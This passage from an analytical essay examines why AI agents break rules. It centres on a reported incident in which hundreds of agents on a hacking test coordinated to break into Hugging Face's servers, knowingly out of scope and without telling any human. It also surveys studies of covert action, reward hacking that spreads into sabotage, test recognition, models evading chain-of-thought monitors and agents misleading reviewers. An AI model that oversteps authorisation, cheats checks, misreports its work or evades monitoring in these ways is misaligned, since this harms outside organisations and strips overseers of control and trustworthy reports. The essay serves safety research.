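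Some agents also drifted from the goal OpenAI had given them. One wrote that its task had been an exploit challenge but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others gave up their own chance of success to help the group. An agent near the end of its budget might volunteer for an experiment likely to wreck its run, so that the rest could learn from the result. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", and it did. Another agent still had a large budget but judged sacrifice "rational" because it thought its own chances were already close to nothing.

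These agents valued a run while it might still earn a pass or help the group, and would give it up when it no longer could, so they clearly did not value staying on above everything else. The philosophical argument predicts this behaviour in an agent for which survival is only a means.

### Signs of hostility

Nothing in either account suggests that the agents sought to hurt Hugging Face or anyone who worked there, and none of the reasons in the table is a wish to do harm. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches of all the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but none was specifically for malice, so they could have missed a rare case. Hostility would have to be common, though, to explain why hundreds of agents joined, and the agents gave plenty of other reasons.

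The agents' behaviour also suggests that they did not want to do damage. The agent that had organised much of the work on the grader hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the ExploitGym targets. After other agents looked for a connection and found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An attacker that wanted to do damage would have had no reason to lose interest once it was inside. Activity against Hugging Face also fell sharply on 12 July, partly because the attack had turned up little about the grader, though many agents' runs had ended by then.

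When Hugging Face cut off access, at least some of the remaining agents reacted calmly. In the investigators' paraphrase, one agent supposed that a service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another noticed that it could restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using, but chose not to because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials.

One exchange shows how uneven these scruples were. An agent discovered that it could send email from a computer the group had taken over. It proposed writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). It asked the group to approve or veto the email, another agent vetoed it, and the first agent obeyed. The agents were breaking into a company's servers, yet they refused to send a misleading email to a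 stranger, as though they had a strong objection to the email and almost none to the break-in. Omohundro's warning about narrow aversions applies here too, since the objection to emailing did not stop the group from looking for the same data by other means.

The incident is therefore a real case that bears on the necessity question. Agents harmed an outside company, and the best available evidence suggests they did it to pass a test. That evidence comes largely from chains of thought, which can omit what drove an action, but the agents' choices of target and their loss of interest support the same conclusion.

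### Knowing the attack was out of scope

Most of the agents do not have the excuse of having misunderstood the task. Wijk and colleagues looked for any agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and found none. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but gave reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

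Refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that worked out that another was probably trying to reach hidden records, judged this to be malicious, and declined to take any part. OpenAI quotes two more refusals, including one from an agent that called the break-in "clearly unethical".

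These refusals bear on whether the three conditions are sufficient. The agent that declined had the same kind of task as the others, could see the same messages, and understood what the attackers hoped to gain. However, it may never have concluded that joining would help with its own task. If it did, it was a real example of the second coffee robot, while hundreds of agents around it behaved like the first.

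At least one of the agents that joined gave the rules enough weight to stop, but only until it received what looked like permission. It wrote that it should do no unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could flag a task and stop, so a simple way to report a broken task might have kept many of the agents from going further.

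OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model attacks out-of-scope systems while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it had been when the model was given the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI provides for its coding agent, Codex. The system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. The tasks were just as hard and the incentive to cheat was the same, so the attack rate depends heavily on something other than the goal, the world model and the obstacle.

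### Where the disregard came from

OpenAI looked for the origin of the behaviour in the research model's training. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original anyway and copied it. In its chain of thought, it had asked whether there might be "a grading integrity issue", then dismissed the worry with "We just need solve. Fine." The copy earned a high score, so training made this kind of behaviour more likely. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. It took control of more of the computer than its task allowed, changed the time, and was rewarded.

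OpenAI then measured how often such actions occurred during a training run that contributed to the model. Complex cheating and probing of off-limits systems became more common as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, had suspected in early August that training was key to what went wrong.

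This is roughly what Turner's weaker claim predicts about training that rewards only success. But OpenAI's measurements don't prove that the reinforcement caused the July attack, and OpenAI says only that it may have contributed. The measurements show behaviour becoming more frequent during one run, with no comparison model trained without those rewards.

The agents' persistence also contributed. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems for a long time, and its agents rarely gave up. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to find and use the message board. Persistence is useful when a task has a solution, but an agent that keeps going after it has tried every permitted idea can only try forbidden ones.

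The agents also adopted goals from one another. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and believes they carried this habit over to unapproved channels. A quarter of the agents in the table joined at least partly because another agent had given them the work. If one agent makes the instrumental inference, others can follow its instructions without making the inference themselves, so the three conditions might hold for a group without holding for every member.

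The missing safeguards explain why the attack succeeded better than they explain why the agents attempted it. OpenAI was not running the chain-of-thought monitors it used in other parts of its research. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI could also have ended the test at any time, but for weeks nobody saw a reason to. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to agents that were using an improvised message board during an earlier ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

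### How far to trust the investigation

The attack certainly happened, because Hugging Face detected it independently and credentials that OpenAI found in its own investigation matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. It is much less certain why the agents carried it out.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which was too much to read without help. They did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had lied to them.

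In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary failed to say plainly that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the agent had approval from the message board. The second copy thus repeated the attackers' mistake about who can give permission. Errors like this would make the agents look better than they were, so the scarcity of hostile or deceptive reasoning in the report is weaker evidence than it would be if people had read everything.

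OpenAI also controlled much of what the investigators could examine and publish. It set the dates they covered and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions did not include whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances or how training had produced the behaviour, so the only analysis of the training run is OpenAI's. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They could quote only thirty extracts from chains of thought and had to paraphrase the others. They say their report notes any place where OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions. OpenAI did share more data on several occasions. When the investigators proposed a broader set in early August, it chose to continue with the existing data, but it supplied a nearly complete set of transcripts later that month.

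The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for including almost none of the models' reasoning. The criticism is fair for the technical report, though OpenAI's shorter account does quote some. Without the outside investigation, readers would have had little basis for questioning OpenAI's emphasis on the search for solutions.

### How often agents do this

A dramatic incident is weak evidence of how common a behaviour is, and here the rate depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but they included almost every agent that was established on the message board when the attack began. Most agents never found the board, so the low overall rate is not evidence that they would have refused to take part.

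Late in July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out 122 test runs with several models in which an agent was meant to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. In 10 of the runs, or 8 per cent, the agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 8 per cent is an average over models that behaved very differently. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports that these attempts were unsuccessful and that AISI knew of no harm from them.

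The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The name suits GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions. According to OpenAI, the model took both while looking for a way into the simulated network, so they served its assigned goal. But the boundary was less clear than in the Hugging Face case. AISI's prompt said which networks were in scope and named some systems that were not. The agents had open internet access without an explanation of how they could use it, and AISI lists this as a possible cause. The counts alone don't show whether an agent went after an outsider because it gave the limits too little weight or because it misunderstood where they were.

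A breach could also result from a misconfigured test. If the test presents a real company as part of the exercise, a model can attack the company with no constraint in its way and without knowing that it is breaking a rule. This is dangerous even if the model is not hostile. But it is not evidence about whether a model will override a constraint that it recognises, so such a breach would not be another example of what happened at Hugging Face.

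OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, has shown similar behaviour in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, describes independent tests that OpenAI included in the model's safety report. Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. It also created fake identities. Sometimes it asked for permission and then carried on without a human's approval, so recognising that it might need permission was not enough to stop it.

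OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office work the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as getting round controls. Both results could be right, since a model has much less reason to break a rule in an office task it can finish by permitted means than in a hacking task. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

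## Experiments that change a model's training

A developer can train two copies of a model differently and give both the same goal, facts and obstacle. If only one copy then breaks a rule, the three conditions can't explain the difference, because both copies meet them. OpenAI's measurements of cheating before the Hugging Face incident didn't include this comparison.

Even with two matched copies, it can be hard to tell what the training changed. It may have raised the competing weight, as developers usually hope. It may instead have made the model better at recognising tests, so that it now expects someone to catch a violation, or worse at finding a way round the rule. A test would show fewer violations in all three cases, but only a higher weight would give people much reason to rely on the model when nobody is checking.

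### Training against secrecy

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to try to reduce *covert actions* by AI models, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The researchers wrote a short set of principles that ruled out covert action, and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason from these principles before acting.

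The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations that looked very different from the training tasks. The rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent of runs before the training to 0.4 per cent afterwards for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The goals and obstacles in the evaluations were the same before and after training, so the roughly thirtyfold fall is strong evidence that something besides the three conditions has a large effect on whether a model breaks a rule.

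It is weaker evidence that this factor is a competing weight, because after the training the models also recognised more often that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of a test and more often when they are not. They could not rule out that increased awareness caused part of the improvement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test and does so 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests before training and 90 per cent afterwards, its measured rate of covert action falls from 8 to 1 per cent, although it behaves no better when it thinks the situation is real.

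Test recognition would have to be almost perfect to explain the whole result for o3, though. The violation rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, which is about 3 per cent of its original level. If only recognition changed, the trained model must have recognised about 97 per cent of the tests, or more if it already recognised some before the training. This is possible, because a model can notice a test without writing about it, but a real change in the competing weight probably accounts for some of the fall.

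The training also worked fairly well on models that already had a goal their developers didn't want, though the researchers still found misbehaviour when they searched harder. But a low rate of covert action doesn't measure what a model does openly. In the scenario that Lynch and colleagues wrote, Claude Opus 4.6 overrode a human decision by putting an experiment on hold, and told the team it had done so.

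### Cheating that spreads to other misconduct

Training can also lower the competing weight. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic took a model trained only to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could cheat on. One cheat was to make a program exit early with the code that signals success, so that the automatic checks appeared to pass.

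The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

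In the most informative version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

Both versions of the model earned rewards for the same acts, so the acts alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for forbidden cheating learns that rules matter little, whereas a model with permission to cheat breaks no rule. If so, each reward for a forbidden act lowers the competing weight. This makes it more plausible that the cheating OpenAI rewarded before the Hugging Face incident contributed to the attack, although Anthropic had taught its model the tricks on purpose.

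### When training produces hostility

A model can come to voice hostility even if nobody trains it to do so. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 6,000 answers to programming requests. The code in these answers had security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The models then sometimes said, in response to questions unrelated to programming, that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20 per cent of the time. A follow-up paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), lists praise for Nazis, lies about plain facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

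The effect depended on why the model was writing flawed code. It did not arise when the training code was secure or when the examples presented insecure code as educational, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A legitimate reason for the flaws therefore worked much as permission to cheat did in Anthropic's study.

A model that praises Nazis in a chat isn't necessarily seeking to hurt people, and it may have no settled aim at all. But a model that gives dangerous medical advice to someone who wants help doesn't complete its task any better by doing so, whereas the models in Anthropic's blackmail experiments did almost no harm when they had nothing to gain from it. Giving such advice therefore looks more like the hostile robot's behaviour than the indifferent one's.

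Dubiński and colleagues mention the interpretation that narrow training of this kind turns the assistant into a broadly misaligned *persona*, a character the model then plays in many settings. The model's medical advice would be just as dangerous whether or not this interpretation is correct.

An AI system can be dangerous without being hostile, but a single system can also be dangerous through both indifference and hostility, and the indifference can come first. Anthropic's model began by cheating for a higher score, which requires no malice, and ended up reasoning about malicious goals. Investigators of a real incident might find an agent that broke a rule to finish its task and also had some tendency to do harm for no gain. Removing its reason to break the rule would then remove only part of the danger.

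### Repairs that depend on the setting

Developers can try to repair this damage by mixing the bad examples with good ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, or using inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues found that each method reduced or eliminated the misbehaviour on the usual test questions, but that it came back when a question resembled the bad training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of them were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

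They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. To imitate the setting of the bad examples, they used a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python. The questions were still not about programming, but many more of the answers were misaligned:

| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code in training | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
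|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Later training on good examples had the same weakness. Models trained on insecure code still showed the effect when a prompt contained cues related to code, even after training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The educational version of the original experiment also proved less reassuring, because GPT-4.1 showed significant misalignment when the test questions included cues from its training prompts.

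After inoculation prompting, a system prompt similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger the misbehaviour even if it meant the opposite. If a developer tells a model during training that it may cheat, a similarly worded instruction not to cheat could later trigger cheating.

The experiments were small and artificial, and the repairs helped somewhat even with the cues present. Inoculation prompting also left less misbehaviour when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic has used it. But the results are a problem for any attempt to measure a model's competing weight. In the inequality q − c > w, w is a single number, but these models behaved as though it were high in one setting and low in another, so a good test result shows only that the weight is high in situations like the test.

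### Ten faults and a team of automated researchers

If developers can measure a fault, they may be able to train it away quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten faults, which included deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. The model they trained had 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

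For all ten faults, the method that scored highest also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. A model that started at 40 per cent would reach 91 per cent with the agents' method and 52 per cent with the humans'. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans had no chance to revise their ideas.

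When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Models apparently need varied examples of a fault to learn more than how to pass one test. This fits Omohundro's worry about narrow aversions.

The training may also have made the models slightly worse at following instructions. On a test of whether a model does exactly what a prompt asks, scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance. Many of the constraints on an agent are instructions, so a method that reduced power-seeking but made a model worse at following instructions might do little to make it safer.

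Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit covering all ten faults, close to the released model's 72 per cent. The researchers tried to avoid the problem that complicates the Apollo result by rejecting any solution that made the model more aware of being tested.

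They did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. A competing weight in a commercial model would have to survive such training, which would tend to reduce it if Turner's weaker claim about training for success is right.

The automated researchers had a goal and rules of their own, and Chen and colleagues confirmed that they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent had only retrained the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed its proposals, for example by disguising a banned plan. The agents knew that their code would be checked, so the low rate doesn't show what they would have done without a check.

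### Restraint and persistence in released models

Differences between released models are harder to explain than differences between matched copies, because developers change many things from one version to the next. Anthropic compared several of its models in a simulation of an earlier hacking test, during which Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access by mistake, had published a malicious software package on a public site. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a later version.

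Anthropic attributes part of the original behaviour to *biased reasoning*. Mythos 5 kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. A model could care a lot about avoiding harm and still cause it if it always concluded that no real people were involved. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic kept out of training, which is better evidence than the comparison between versions.

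Mythos 5 also seems to have given little weight to the risk of harm. When Anthropic edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in a similar test, responded more to correction. It was significantly less likely to go ahead when given added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

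OpenAI's attempts to train restraint also had mixed results. After the Hugging Face incident, it trained GPT-6 Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably. The model did well in OpenAI's own tests but poorly in AISI's simulated hacking tests. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less.

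Some of that increase may come from greater skill, because a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail to complete it. Skill doesn't explain the runs in which Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, justifying it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI cautioned that the model's awareness of the simulation might have influenced some of its actions.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse by OpenAI's own standards. The company had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done. It sometimes continued a task without asking for permission or used outside tools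 when that could be unsafe.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles.

Training could plausibly teach an agent to treat a lack of permission like any other obstacle. An agent that can't find a file should usually look for another way to get the information, but one that lacks permission to open the file should usually ask. A score that depends only on finished work rewards getting past both obstacles. OpenAI did not know what had caused the regression when it shelved the model, and said it would investigate, so this is only a likely explanation. The case does show that a competing weight can fall from one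 version to the next even when the company is trying to raise it, and that the company's tests can catch the fall before release.

Later models reversed some of the decline. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about what blocked it, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. In its safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

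GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground because scores have stayed level while the tests have become more misleading. He may be right, but the scores would look the same if the model had only become better at recognising tests and behaved no differently in real use. The model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, which removes one way of finding out which explanation is right. OpenAI had seen GPT-6 Astra evade monitoring mostly when instructed to try.

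OpenAI has used network restrictions as well as training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in September and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. A barrier like this works no matter how little weight a model gives to rules, as long as the barrier has no gaps. The pause followed an incident on 20 September, described in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in which a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot through a flaw in the network restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.
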